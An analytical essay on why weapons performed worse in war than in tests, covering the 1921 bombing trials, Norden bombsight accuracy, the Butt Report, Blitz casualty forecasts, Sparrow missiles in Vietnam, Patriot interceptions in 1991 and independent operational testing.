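The 16 direct hits did little serious damage because none of the bombs could get through the armoured decks. The near misses sank the ship, because when a bomb bursts under water beside a hull, the water confines the blast and drives it against the plates. Near misses on the first day had partly flooded the engine rooms by the next morning. Then three of the 2,000-pound bombs burst close alongside, and the ship rolled over 22 minutes after the first bomb of that size fell.

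The officers who ran the test listed reasons for caution about the result. The *Ostfriesland* lay at anchor, with no crew to pump out water or close off leaks. Nobody shot at the bombers, which flew low in good summer weather and followed a line of destroyers to the target. General John Pershing, who had led the American army in France, hoped nobody would treat the result as conclusive for modern battleships, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2021). In a report quoted by 19FortyFive, a joint Army and Navy board concluded that the battleship was still "the backbone of the fleet".

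A less famous test three weeks earlier was closer to combat conditions. The Navy steered the old battleship *Iowa* by radio, and thirteen seaplanes had to find her somewhere in 25,000 square miles of sea. According to HistoryCentral, they found her in just under two hours. They dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet, about twice the height of the other attacks, and two hit. That hit rate was 2.5%, compared with 25% against the *Ostfriesland*, even though the *Iowa* was only zigzagging slowly and was not firing back.

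Johnson objected that 15 of the bombs would have hit if the *Iowa* had been as big as the *Ostfriesland*. But the *Ostfriesland*'s deck had only about twice the area, so 15 hits instead of two would mean that a surprising number of bombs landed just outside the *Iowa*'s outline. Johnson had also taken a side in the dispute, and he later wrote a second account, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, to correct what he called distortions in the published versions.

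The battle of Midway in June 1942 was a serious test of high-level bombers against warships. The Army's four-engined B-17s attacked a Japanese fleet that was steaming fast, turning and shooting back. They dropped a few hundred bombs over several attacks, mostly from high altitude. The crews reported many hits, but Japanese records show none. A bomb dropped from 20,000 feet takes about 35 seconds to fall. In that time a ship at 25 knots travels about 450 metres, nearly twice the length of the largest carrier there, so a captain who saw the bombs leave the aircraft had time to turn.

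Dive bombing shortened the bomb's fall, leaving ships less time to evade. A bomb released at 1,500 feet in a steep dive at 280 miles an hour lands in three to four seconds, enough time for the ship to move about 45 metres. At Midway, American carrier dive bombers wrecked three Japanese carriers within minutes and a fourth that afternoon.

Torpedo bombers had a mixed record. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya, mainly with torpedoes. Both ships were manoeuvring and firing but had no fighter cover. At Midway the American carriers sent out 41 torpedo planes, lost about 35 and hit nothing.

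The 1921 test showed that a large explosion beside the hull could sink a battleship, but not that level bombers could drop a bomb that close to a ship that was free to move. Mitchell's opponents made mistakes too. Johnson expected carriers to fly only light fighters and scouts, and thought that fighters would keep a fleet safe from bombers.

### The Norden bombsight

The Navy had commissioned a precise sight for high-level bombing from Carl Norden, a Dutch-born engineer. It turned to dive bombing in the 1930s (Correll, 2008, *Daylight Precision Bombing*), but the Army's airmen still trusted the sight. They planned to win wars by flying over the enemy's defences in daylight and destroying particular power stations, refineries and factories.

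The Norden sight was a telescope joined to a gyroscope and a mechanical computer. The gyroscope kept the telescope steady while the aircraft rocked. The bombardier entered the airspeed, altitude and wind, found the target and held the crosshairs on it. The computer worked out how far the wind would push the bomb and where to release it, and steered the aircraft to that point through the autopilot.

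Small errors in the settings mattered a great deal. Correll cites the historian Stephen McFarland's example of a B-17 flying at 160 miles an hour at 23,000 feet. It had to drop its bomb 8,875 feet short of the target, and the bomb fell for 38 seconds. If the bombardier had the speed wrong by two miles an hour, the bomb landed about 110 feet off, because the error acted throughout the fall.

Newspapers wrote that the Norden bombsight could put a bomb in a pickle barrel. In 1940 the president of the Norden company said that a 15-foot square was not "a very difficult target to hit" from 30,000 feet. In practice drops that year, the average Army bombardier missed by 400 feet from 15,000 feet, usually in clear weather and aiming at a huge painted circle.

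Analysts usually measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aiming point in which half the bombs land. If the misses follow a bell curve in every direction, the share of bombs landing within a distance *r* is 1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²). With a CEP of 1,000 feet, half the bombs land within 1,000 feet, 16% within 500 and fewer than 1% within 100. Doubling the CEP cuts hits on a small target to a quarter. Wartime reports often give the average miss instead, which is about 6% larger than the CEP if the misses follow a bell curve.

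### What the planners allowed for

The Army's planners did not believe that a bomber could hit a pickle barrel. *Victory Plan (Part B)* records their calculations, made in the summer of 1941, of how many bombers the United States would need against Germany. Using typical errors from practice bombing at 20,000 feet, they calculated that a bomb aimed at a target 100 feet square had a 12.3% chance of landing neither short nor long and a 9.7% chance of landing neither left nor right, which gave it a 1.2% chance of hitting. They concluded that 220 bombers would give a 90% chance of at least one hit.

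The planners then adjusted their estimate for combat. Their only evidence was 15 British attacks on one target, in which errors had been about 2.25 times as large as on the British practice range. Errors that much larger in both directions spread the bombs over about five times the area, so the planners multiplied the force by five, to 1,080 bomber flights for each target.

In 1942 the planners could use results from the first B-17 raids on occupied Europe, where average errors ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet. *Requirements for Air Ascendancy* assumed a long-run error of 1,000 feet, about one and a half times the error in practice bombing. The planners expected accuracy to improve because the first crews had been poorly trained. Their diagrams put half the bombs within the 1,000-foot circle, and the 1941 arithmetic gives nearly the same figure.

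In 1943, according to Correll, only 16% of the bombs dropped by the Eighth Air Force, the American force flying from England, landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Correll gives its average error that year as 1,200 feet, but if the errors had followed a bell curve with that average, about 40% of the bombs would have landed within 1,000 feet. The average probably left out bombs that went wildly astray. The 16% figure implies that half the bombs landed within about 2,000 feet, a radius known as the CEP. That was twice the CEP planners had assumed, so a small target would take about a quarter of the hits they expected.

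How much accuracy fell between practice and combat depends on the measure. Errors grow roughly in proportion to height, so the average practice error of 400 feet from 15,000 feet becomes about 560 feet from 21,000, the Eighth Air Force's usual height. That would put about 90% of bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. In 1943 the figure was 16%, lower by a factor of about 6. The chance of a bomb hitting a small building at the aiming point was lower by a factor of about 14.

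Most bombs that landed inside the circle still missed the target. The planners described a typical German power station as 500 feet by 300, about 5% of the circle's area, and quoted a British estimate that destroying it took 17 hits. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a government inquiry, found that about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. At that rate, about 1% would have hit the power station, and 17 hits would have taken about 1,700 bombs.

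### Cloud, fighters, flak and formations

Cloud, smoke and industrial haze hid many targets. According to WW2 Weapons' *Bombing accuracy*, an average B-17 group aiming by eye with less than half cloud cover could expect to put 32% of its bombs within 1,000 feet. The Survey's figure for all conditions was 20%, which suggests that bad weather reduced accuracy by a factor of about 1.6. Even crews who could see the target were only about a third as accurate as in practice runs.

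German fighters made American bombing less accurate by forcing B-17s to fly in tight formations, in which every gunner could cover his neighbours. American airmen had wrongly believed that the new bombers flew too high and fast for fighters to catch. An aircraft in formation could not manoeuvre freely to aim its own bombs, and the bombs of a wide formation landed in a wide pattern, most of it outside any single factory. WW2 Weapons estimates that formations three aircraft wide were 45% more accurate than formations nine wide.

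Anti-aircraft fire, or flak, made crews fly higher and hurry their bombing runs. A bombardier needed a long, straight and level run to settle the sight, but that was also the easiest path for German gunners to predict. Flak became the main danger as German fighters weakened. *Flak versus Heavy Bombers* reports that from June to August 1944, flak caused about two-thirds of the 700 American heavy bomber losses and nearly all the damage to 13,000 others.

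The fall from 90% to 20% is a factor of 4.5. If cloud accounts for a factor of 1.6 and wide formations for 1.45, a factor of about 2 is left for flak, haste and short training. This division is rough because the causes overlapped. For example, clouds that hid a factory from the bombers also kept some gunners from seeing the bombers.

In October 1943, more than 250 B-17s attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, deep inside Germany, without fighters to protect them. One bomb in ten landed within 500 feet of the target, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*, and Correll puts the bomber losses at 28%.

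### The Butt Report

The RAF gave up daylight bombing raids over Germany in 1940 because it was losing too many aircraft. At night, its crews had trouble finding the right city. They navigated mostly by calculating their position from speed, heading and time, and if they misjudged the wind, they could fly far off course without noticing.

In the summer of 1941 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, to check the crews' reports. Some bombers carried cameras that photographed the ground as the bombs fell. Fandom's *Butt Report* describes how Butt compared 633 of these photographs, from June and July, with the crews' claims. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, one in three had come within five miles of it.

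| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers 78 square miles. The Butt Report also left out aircraft that turned back or never claimed to have found the target, so the share of all aircraft sent out that came within five miles was lower than one in three.

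The differences between the rows point to navigation as the main cause. Ports on the French coast were close, and crews could often make out the coastline even at night. The Ruhr was farther away, heavily defended and covered in industrial haze. Moonlight alone raised the success rate sixfold. Crews usually believed their own reports, because they had bombed something they took for the target and only the photographs could show otherwise.

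The Butt Report led the British to accept that their bombers could not hit factories at night. From 1942 the bombers mostly aimed at the centres of large cities, which crews could hit if they found them.

### How the gap narrowed by 1944

Radio solved much of the navigation problem. With a system called Gee, in use from March 1942, a navigator compared the arrival times of pulses from three stations in England and read off his position on a chart. With Oboe, from December 1942, two ground stations measured their distance to an aircraft and signalled when it should release its bombs. Oboe was far more accurate, but a pair of stations could guide only one aircraft at a time, and the curve of the earth limited its range to about as far as the Ruhr.

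The British therefore fitted Oboe to a few fast aircraft that dropped coloured markers on the target. The Pathfinder Force, which Bomber Command set up in August 1942, marked targets for hundreds of less skilled crews, who then had only to aim at the markers. But a misplaced marker could send a whole raid astray.

The American Colonel Curtis LeMay used a similar idea by day. He put the best bombardiers in the leading aircraft, and the rest of the formation dropped its bombs when the leader did.

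Long-range escorts mattered more for survival. In early 1943 the Eighth Air Force lost up to 8% of its bombers on a raid, and a crew had to fly 25 raids. About 12% of crews would finish at a constant 8% loss rate, compared with 69% at 1.5%, the average over the whole campaign. Losses fell mostly because of the P-51 Mustang, a fighter that could reach the most distant targets with extra fuel tanks. By early 1944 American fighters were destroying the German fighter force, so the bombers could fly much lower and aim more carefully.

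Analysts working for the air force studied photographs of bomb patterns and changed the formations and methods to suit. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* credits this operational research with part of the improvement.

| Eighth Air Force and related figures | Bombs within 1,000 feet |
|---|---|
| October 1942 | Under 15% |
| 1943 | 16% |
| October 1944 | Over 60% |
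| February 1945, the peak | 70% |
| Europe, whole war, Strategic Bombing Survey | About 20% |
| Eighth Air Force, whole war, Correll | 32% |

The late figures are hard to reconcile with an average of 20%, because the Americans dropped most of their bombs in the last year and a half of the war. The monthly figures probably count only bombs that crews aimed by eye, not those they dropped through cloud using radar. Fighters, flak, height, tactics and crew experience all changed between 1942 and 1944, so the table cannot show how much any one remedy contributed.

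The gains in accuracy did not carry over to Japan. From late 1944 the new B-29 bombers attacked aircraft factories there from about 30,000 feet, where they met the jet stream, a wind that could add 250 miles an hour to their speed over the ground. The Norden sight could not correct for such strong winds. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1946) found that fewer than 10% of the bombs in these raids hit the target areas. Air forces came close to pickle-barrel accuracy only with the guided weapons of the 1990s. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki hardly needed such accuracy, and it was about as powerful as the test bomb of the same design.

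### Fifty casualties a ton

German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War, killing 1,413 people and injuring about 3,400, or 16 casualties a ton. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), explains how the Air Staff, the air force's planners, based a forecast on this experience.

To estimate casualties in crowded cities, the Air Staff looked at the 18 aeroplane raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The sixteen night raids had caused 52 casualties per ton of bombs, and the two day raids 121. The day raid on 13 June 1917 killed 162 people and injured 432, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). In 1924 the Air Staff judged it "fair to assume" 50 casualties per ton in dense areas, a third of them deaths.

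Next they needed the number of tons. That estimate rose with the German air force:

| Year of estimate | Expected weight of bombs |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day on London |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day, with up to 3,500 in the first 24 hours |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

In 1937 a government committee estimated that 60 days of air attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, assuming 600 tons of bombs a day and 50 casualties a ton. By then, as Titmuss reports in *The Expected Consequences*, most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from. The Ministry of Health used it to estimate a need for between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office calculated how much timber the coffins would require,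 found it unaffordable and considered mass graves.

The forecast got worse after bombers supporting Franco attacked Barcelona in March 1938. Reports gave 3,000 casualties from 42 tons of bombs, or about 72 a ton, and Britain's civil defence planners adopted that figure too. It again came from a few raids on a crowded city, chosen because they had caused so many casualties.

The main German attack on British cities, the Blitz, lasted from September 1940 to May 1941. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss gives a figure of 15 to 20 casualties, including four or five deaths, for each ton of high explosive dropped on a large city. The forecasts of 50 and 72 casualties per ton were 2.5 to nearly 5 times that figure.

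The error in total deaths was much bigger. By British estimates, about 57,000 tons of bombs had fallen on Britain by the end of 1941, more than the 36,000 in the sixty-day forecast. At the forecast rate they would have killed about 950,000 people. *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* gives 43,685 deaths for 1940 and 1941, about one twenty-second of that. The lower death rate in big cities explains a factor of nearly 4. The remaining factor of about 6 arises because the planners in effect assumed that every ton would land on a dense city. Many bombs fell on small towns or in fields, since German crews also had to find their targets at night, and the total includes incendiary bombs, which mostly damaged buildings.

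The government had sent many children and mothers to the country, and people slept in shelters, which lowered the casualty rate inside the cities. The rate also depended heavily on population density. In London, it was about 20 casualties a ton where more than 40 people lived on an acre and 2.9 where fewer than five did. The switch to night raids explains little, because the Air Staff had based its forecast of 50 casualties a ton on night raids. The forecast probably contributed to its own error, because officials who expected 600,000 deaths built shelters and planned evacuations more thoroughly than they might have otherwise.

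The planners also underestimated how many houses each ton of bombs would destroy or damage. They had expected at least 500,000 houses to be destroyed and one or two million damaged in the first year, but from far heavier bombing than took place. For every civilian killed, 35 people were made homeless, temporarily or permanently, and the total reached about 2.25 million by June 1941. The government had issued a million burial forms but had made few plans for the homeless.

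A later British forecast received undeserved praise for its accuracy. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood estimated what 500 bombers would do to a typical town, using Coventry as their example. A government book of 1947 said that the November 1940 raid on Coventry had "exactly confirmed" their figures. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers came, carrying half the number of bombs the forecast had assumed. If the total damage did match, each bomb did about twice as much as Bernal and Garwood had predicted.

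On the night of 9 March 1945, LeMay sent B-29s over Tokyo at low altitude with about 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs. The raid burned a quarter of the city and killed some 84,000 people, about 50 deaths a ton, or three times the rate the Air Staff had assumed for London. Tokyo's houses were wooden and close together, and the Americans had practised on replicas. In Germany, the Survey estimated 300,000 civilian deaths from 1.36 million tons, about 0.2 a ton, though the Allies aimed much of that tonnage at railways, airfields and oil plants. Deaths per ton varied by a factor of more than 200 within one war, so no single multiplier could have predicted them accurately.

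### What the bombing achieved

The casualty forecasts reflected a belief that bombing would break civilians' will to fight. In 1938 a committee of psychiatrists told the government to expect three psychiatric cases for every physical casualty, and London's police chief asked for 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds fleeing the city. Neither mass hysteria nor a stampede occurred.

Germany received about twenty times the bomb tonnage that fell on Britain. The Survey interviewed a cross-section of Germans and concluded that morale fell, that people lost faith in victory and their leaders, and that most wanted the war to end. But they kept going to work, which the Survey attributed to living in a police state, where people had few ways to act on their discontent. Hamburg came closest to the airmen's hopes. After British raids destroyed about a third of its houses in the summer of 1943, the armaments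 minister Albert Speer told Hitler that a series of such attacks might quickly end the war, but no later raid had the same effect.

Bombing cities also did little to German industry for most of the war. The Survey studied ten bombed cities and found that production usually recovered within weeks, because most factories stood on the outskirts. Arms production roughly tripled under Speer. These findings, which critics of the campaign often quote, do not show that the raids were useless, because production might have grown even faster without them. The Survey also found that German industry started the war with idle machines and single shifts, so it had room to grow while absorbing damage.

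Defenders of the campaign point to its last year. Correll's *Airpower Was Decisive* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), which takes its title from the Survey's verdict on the war in western Europe, reports that bombing cut rail traffic, steel production and aviation fuel by 50 to 90%. American escort fighters also wore down the German air force so badly that it flew fewer than 100 sorties against the Normandy landings. General Ira Eaker, who had commanded the Eighth Air Force, argued that his 200 bombers had tied down a million Germans at guns and fighter bases and another million on fire-watching and repairs. Speer said much the same after the war. Eaker was defending his own record, and Speer, as a defeated minister, had reason to blame the bombers, but the guns and crews existed and Germany could not use them against the Soviet Union.

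The Survey did not separate the effect of the heaviest city raids on German production after the autumn of 1944 from other causes, such as the Allied armies' advance from both sides and the raids on the railways. The United States and Britain each lost about 79,000 airmen in the air war over Europe. Whether the Allies would have gained more by using the same men and factories for infantry, tanks or landing craft depends on how Germany would have used the resources it spent on defending and repairing its cities.

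## Guided missiles in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War

Over North Vietnam, American crews fired about ten air-to-air missiles for each aircraft they shot down, even though a guided missile corrects its course in flight and so ought to avoid much of the error of bullets and unguided bombs. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot, a ground-launched missile, seemed to stop nearly every Iraqi missile it was fired at. Later studies found a much lower success rate, and some analysts doubt that the Patriot destroyed any of them.

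### The Sparrow and its tests

The Sparrow was the long-range missile of the F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter in Vietnam. The F-4's two-man crew found a target on the radar, locked on and launched. The Sparrow carried a radar receiver but no transmitter, so the crew had to keep the fighter's radar beam on the target until the missile arrived. The missile steered towards the reflections, and a fuse that sensed the target set off the warhead. It could attack through cloud and from any direction. The Sidewinder, the F-4's shorter-range missile, homed on engine heat and needed no help after launch.

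In July 1968 the US Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why its missiles were failing. His team's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969), usually called the Ault Report, gives success rates for each step of a Sparrow launch. The first column below covers the Navy's own firings of newly built missiles at Point Mugu, California, and the second covers firings by the fleet in the United States. Most of the combat figures come from Red Baron, a Defense Department study of air fighting over Vietnam.

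| Step | New missiles, test centre | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and missile guidance work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew launches correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuse works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole chain | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The missiles' performance fell by a factor of 4.4 (57 ÷ 13) between the test centre and combat. It had already fallen by a factor of 2.5 in the fleet's firings in the United States, where there was no enemy fire. Combat added only a further factor of 1.8, nearly all of it from crew errors and motors that failed to light.

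### Why launches failed

The largest loss was in the radar and guidance. Ault's team found that the radar and fire-control system of the newest F-4 ran for only five to ten hours between failures, and its built-in test identified the faulty part only 18% of the time. The Navy did not overhaul the older system until July 1968.

The missiles also wore out before anyone fired them. Sparrows hung under their aircraft through repeated catapult launches and deck landings, and Navy rules allowed 50 flights before a full check ashore. Faulty missiles from carriers off Vietnam went back to the United States and took 270 to 296 days to return. About 31% of the guidance units were in this repair cycle at any time. Crews who also handled bombs loaded the Sparrows without proper equipment, and according to the report, missiles handled like bombs often failed.

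A quarter of the Sparrows that crews tried to fire in combat misfired. Engineers had designed the missile to slide off a rail, but the F-4 pushed it clear of the aircraft before its motor ignited. Naval Air Systems Command blamed the misfires on the complicated connections this required.

Crews also launched missiles from outside their envelope, the set of distances, angles and speeds from which a missile can reach its target. The F-4's computer worked out the Sparrow's envelope for a large bomber flying high and straight, but crews in Vietnam were fighting small, turning MiGs at low altitude. They had to judge the envelope by eye, and checking the instruments that might have helped meant looking down into the cockpit. The Sparrow also took about 5.2 seconds to launch after the decision to fire, and in that time a fighter flying at 230 metres a second in a 4-g turn changes direction by about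 50 degrees.

Fear was probably not the main reason for these errors. When experienced Navy pilots fought mock battles over an instrumented range at Point Mugu, they took about half of their simulated shots outside the envelope.

American rules of engagement made matters worse. For much of the war, crews had to see and identify an aircraft before they fired, because most aircraft over North Vietnam were American. This gave up the Sparrow's main advantage, its range, and brought the F-4 into the close, turning fights for which the missile was least suited. The Ault Report lists the rules among the factors to examine but gives no figure for their effect. The table would miss part of that effect because it leaves out crews that were not allowed to fire. It does include the close-range shots that the rules encouraged, mostly as crew errors.

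Fixing any one problem would not have made the Sparrow missile effective in combat. If every crew had launched as well as the crews at the test centre, the combat success rate would have risen from 13% to about 19%. Restoring the radar and guidance to test-centre standard would have raised it to about 27%.

### What training and repair changed

Ault's team made well over a hundred recommendations, many of them about supply and paperwork. The team wanted the Navy to stop redesigning the missiles and make the existing ones reliable. It also wanted Sparrows repaired in the Philippines and every F-4 pilot to fire at least two Sparrows and two Sidewinders a year. Some squadrons had gone to war with aircraft that had never fired a missile. The team also asked for an advanced fighter school at Miramar, California, to replace the expertise the Navy had lost when it closed its gunnery unit in 1960.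 The school opened in 1969 and became known as TOPGUN.

According to War on the Rocks, American aircraft had been shooting down only two enemy aircraft for each one they lost, compared with ten in Korea. Histories of the school usually put the Navy's ratio in 1972 at about twelve to one. But Navy crews won nearly all of those fights with Sidewinders, so the school probably helped more by teaching them to get into a good position than by improving their results with the Sparrow.

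| Period | Sparrow hit rate | Sidewinder hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 to 1968 | 8% (27 of 340) | 16% (29 of 187) |
| 1972 to 1973 | 11% | 19% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 51% | 67% |

These figures cover all the American services and come from CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*. The 8% for the Sparrow is lower than Ault's 13%, probably because the two counts include different firings. After four years of attention, the Sparrow's hit rate rose by about three percentage points. The large improvement came with new versions of both missiles, though the Iraqi pilots of 1991 were also easier opponents, and many were trying to escape.

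### Patriot meets the Scud

The Patriot was new to the job of intercepting ballistic missiles in 1991. It was originally designed to fight Soviet aircraft over Europe flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, according to *Patriot Missile Software Problem*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (then the General Accounting Office). A later version, PAC-2, had a faster fuse and heavier fragments to destroy short-range ballistic missiles. The Army described PAC-2's tests against missile targets as completely successful, according to *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth 1992), a report to Congress. The Army owned three PAC-2 missiles when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. By January, factories working around the clock had produced hundreds.

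Iraq fired about 80 missiles that reached the area of Israel or Saudi Arabia. They were Soviet Scuds that Iraqi engineers had lengthened to double their range. They flew at 2.0 to 2.2 kilometres a second, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 for the missiles the Patriot's designers had in mind. They tended to break up as they fell, so the warhead came down ahead of a stream of debris, sometimes in a spiral. This design flaw unintentionally made them harder to intercept. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, Patriot batteries fired at least 45% of their 158 missiles at debris or false targets. Postol (1992), a physicist at MIT, testified that one Patriot seemed to have homed on a piece of fuel tank while the warhead flew on and exploded.

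A Patriot could damage an incoming missile's warhead only if its own warhead exploded within about 5 to 10 metres of it. The two missiles approached each other at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second and covered 10 metres in about three thousandths of a second, so the fuse had to be almost perfectly timed.

The worst loss came on 25 February, when a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there never fired. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using a value for one tenth that was too small by about one part in a million. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that the battery had been running continuously for over 100 hours. By then the clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels nearly 700 metres in that time, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place.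 The designers had assumed that a battery would move every few hours, which would have restarted its clock long before the error mattered. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy.

### The shrinking success rate

Patriot batteries fired at least one missile at each of about 44 Scuds. On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, that 41 of 42 Scuds had been intercepted (*New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1992). The Army put the success rate at 96% in March 1991, 69% that May and 59% in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review of the dispute by physicists at the American Physical Society's request. The 59% seems to include a few Scuds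 that the Army thought the Patriot had only diverted or weakened. Without them the rate was 52%.

The early figures were wrong partly because a Patriot that missed looked like one that hit. It blew itself up if it found no target, so television viewers still saw an explosion. The operators' screens were also misleading. Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance from the target, where it had almost no chance of doing damage, and the computer would still record a kill.

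The Army had little good data on the Patriot's performance because it did not run recorders on the batteries, apparently for fear that they would make the system malfunction. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony for GAO, describes the two sources behind the Army's claimed success rate of about 70%. One was a spreadsheet of telephone reports in which operators sometimes claimed more Scuds than Iraq had launched. The other was a survey of ground damage by one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and covered about a third of the engagements there. He often arrived after soldiers had filled in the craters. One photograph, supposedly of a Scud warhead disabled by a Patriot, actually showed a fuel tank. Where no damage was found, the survey counted the warhead as destroyed by the Patriot, though some units had never looked for damage.

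The Army did not check that assumption against Scuds that nobody had fired at. The House committee found that some of those also broke up and failed to explode. If a fifth of all warheads were duds, Patriots that never hit anything would still have a 20% success rate by this method.

The Army then redid its analysis and said it had high confidence of success in only 25% of the engagements, or about 11 Scuds. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reported strong evidence, such as a recovered warhead with holes from Patriot fragments, for about 9%, or four Scuds. For the other 16%, the evidence showed at best that a Patriot had come close. The 9% covers only documented successes, though it is often quoted as Patriot's success rate. The true rate could be higher if searchers missed some damaged warheads, or lower if some of the four Scuds had failed for other reasons.

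### Miss distances on television

News crews had filmed many of the Patriot engagements with Scuds at night. George Lewis and Theodore Postol, both at MIT, collected the tapes and analysed them in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993). A television camera takes 30 pictures a second, and a Scud warhead about 11 kilometres up moves roughly 70 metres between pictures. Using this movement as a scale, they measured the distance from the warhead to the Patriot's fireball in the first picture that showed the fireball. If the distance was at least three times the warhead's movement between pictures, they called the attempt a clear miss.

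The Patriot might have exploded up to a thirtieth of a second before the video frame that first showed the fireball, so the analysts subtracted the distance the Scud would have travelled in that time. That left about 140 metres, at least 14 times the distance at which the Patriot's fragments were dangerous. The analysts scored 24 of 32 attempts to hit 17 Scuds as clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the warhead, so they looked for further evidence, such as a flash when the warhead reached the ground. Including 12 more Scuds that cameras had caught less completely, they counted 28 failures, one undecided case and no destroyed warheads among 29 Scuds.

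The Army refused to use the tapes. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) agreed that they could not settle the matter, citing experts who said that the cameras were too slow and that one camera cannot measure distance. GAO had not examined the tapes itself. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at a Washington think tank, argued that a successful Patriot would nearly always appear to explode behind its target, because the Scud would have moved on before the next picture. Sullivan and colleagues accepted this but found that it did not affect the results, because the delay can account for a miss of at most one jump, the distance the Scud moved between pictures. In every attempt, the explosion either covered the warhead or missed it by at least three jumps.

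The manufacturer's reply was stronger on other points. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), Raytheon engineers Stein and Kantelis, with Zimmerman, argued that the scoring rules made success nearly impossible. A Patriot could disable a warhead by putting a few fragments through it without changing its path, and Lewis and Postol would still have scored a failure if they saw a flash on the ground. By the reply's count, 12 of the 29 cases depended mainly on such flashes, 8 on serious damage and only 4 on clear misses alone. Sullivan and colleagues also list two of the 12 as clear misses.

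Whether a flash shows that a warhead exploded depends on what hit the ground. A whole Scud arriving at full speed releases about 2,300 million joules even without exploding, about twice the energy of the explosive in its warhead. But most of these Scuds had broken up, and a detached 300-kilogram warhead falling at about a kilometre a second carries only about 150 million joules, a seventh of the energy of the explosion. A bright flash from such a warhead is therefore more likely to have been a detonation, though Stein and colleagues point out that even tiny metal cubes flash when they hit a target at high speed. They also report that in two engagements where the video showed only clear misses, searchers found Scud debris containing Patriot fragments or holes made by them. If so, either the video method failed at least twice or the damage came from another Patriot outside the frame.

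The Army's score and the video score cannot both be right. Lewis and Postol were sure that their 29 cases included at least 27 different Scuds, which leaves at least 26 failures. Even if Patriot had stopped every other Scud, it would have succeeded against 18 of 44, or 41%, not the Army's 59%. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, and General Dan Shomron, its military chief, also later said that Patriot had stopped at most one Scud over Israel, where it engaged about 16. The evidence suggests that Patriot disabled a handful of warheads at most. The later versions used against Russian missiles in Ukraine have different hardware, so this record does not predict how well they work.

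Assuming the tests were completely successful, the Patriot's degradation factor is about 1.7 using the Army's score and 11 using the evidence that GAO called strong. The Army assigned its scoring to nine of its officials, mostly from the office that ran the Patriot programme, and paid Raytheon $520,000 to help. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) also found that many claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs in the same war were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify.

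### Independent operational testing

The Sparrow's figures are a good argument for testing weapons with ordinary crews. Anyone who planned from the fleet's 23% would have overestimated the missile's combat performance by a factor of 1.8, compared with 4.4 for the test centre's 57%. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that has overseen such tests since the 1980s, must approve the plans for every operational test of a major weapon, and does not answer to the manager whose programme is being tested. It also oversees live-fire tests, which use real munitions to measure how well a weapon kills and how well it survives being hit. These rules govern tests, not combat, so they did not apply to the scoring of Patriot's war record.

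Even independent testers can test a weapon only against threats they can reproduce. Speakers at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Key Challenges for Effective Testing and Evaluation Across Department of Defense Ranges* (2021) said that intelligence about a new enemy weapon took three to five years to reach a test range. The radar simulators used to test the F-35 fighter copied threats about ten years old, and the ranges could present only a few dozen threats at once. Most electronic-warfare ranges were in remote places with little other radio traffic, unlike battlefields.

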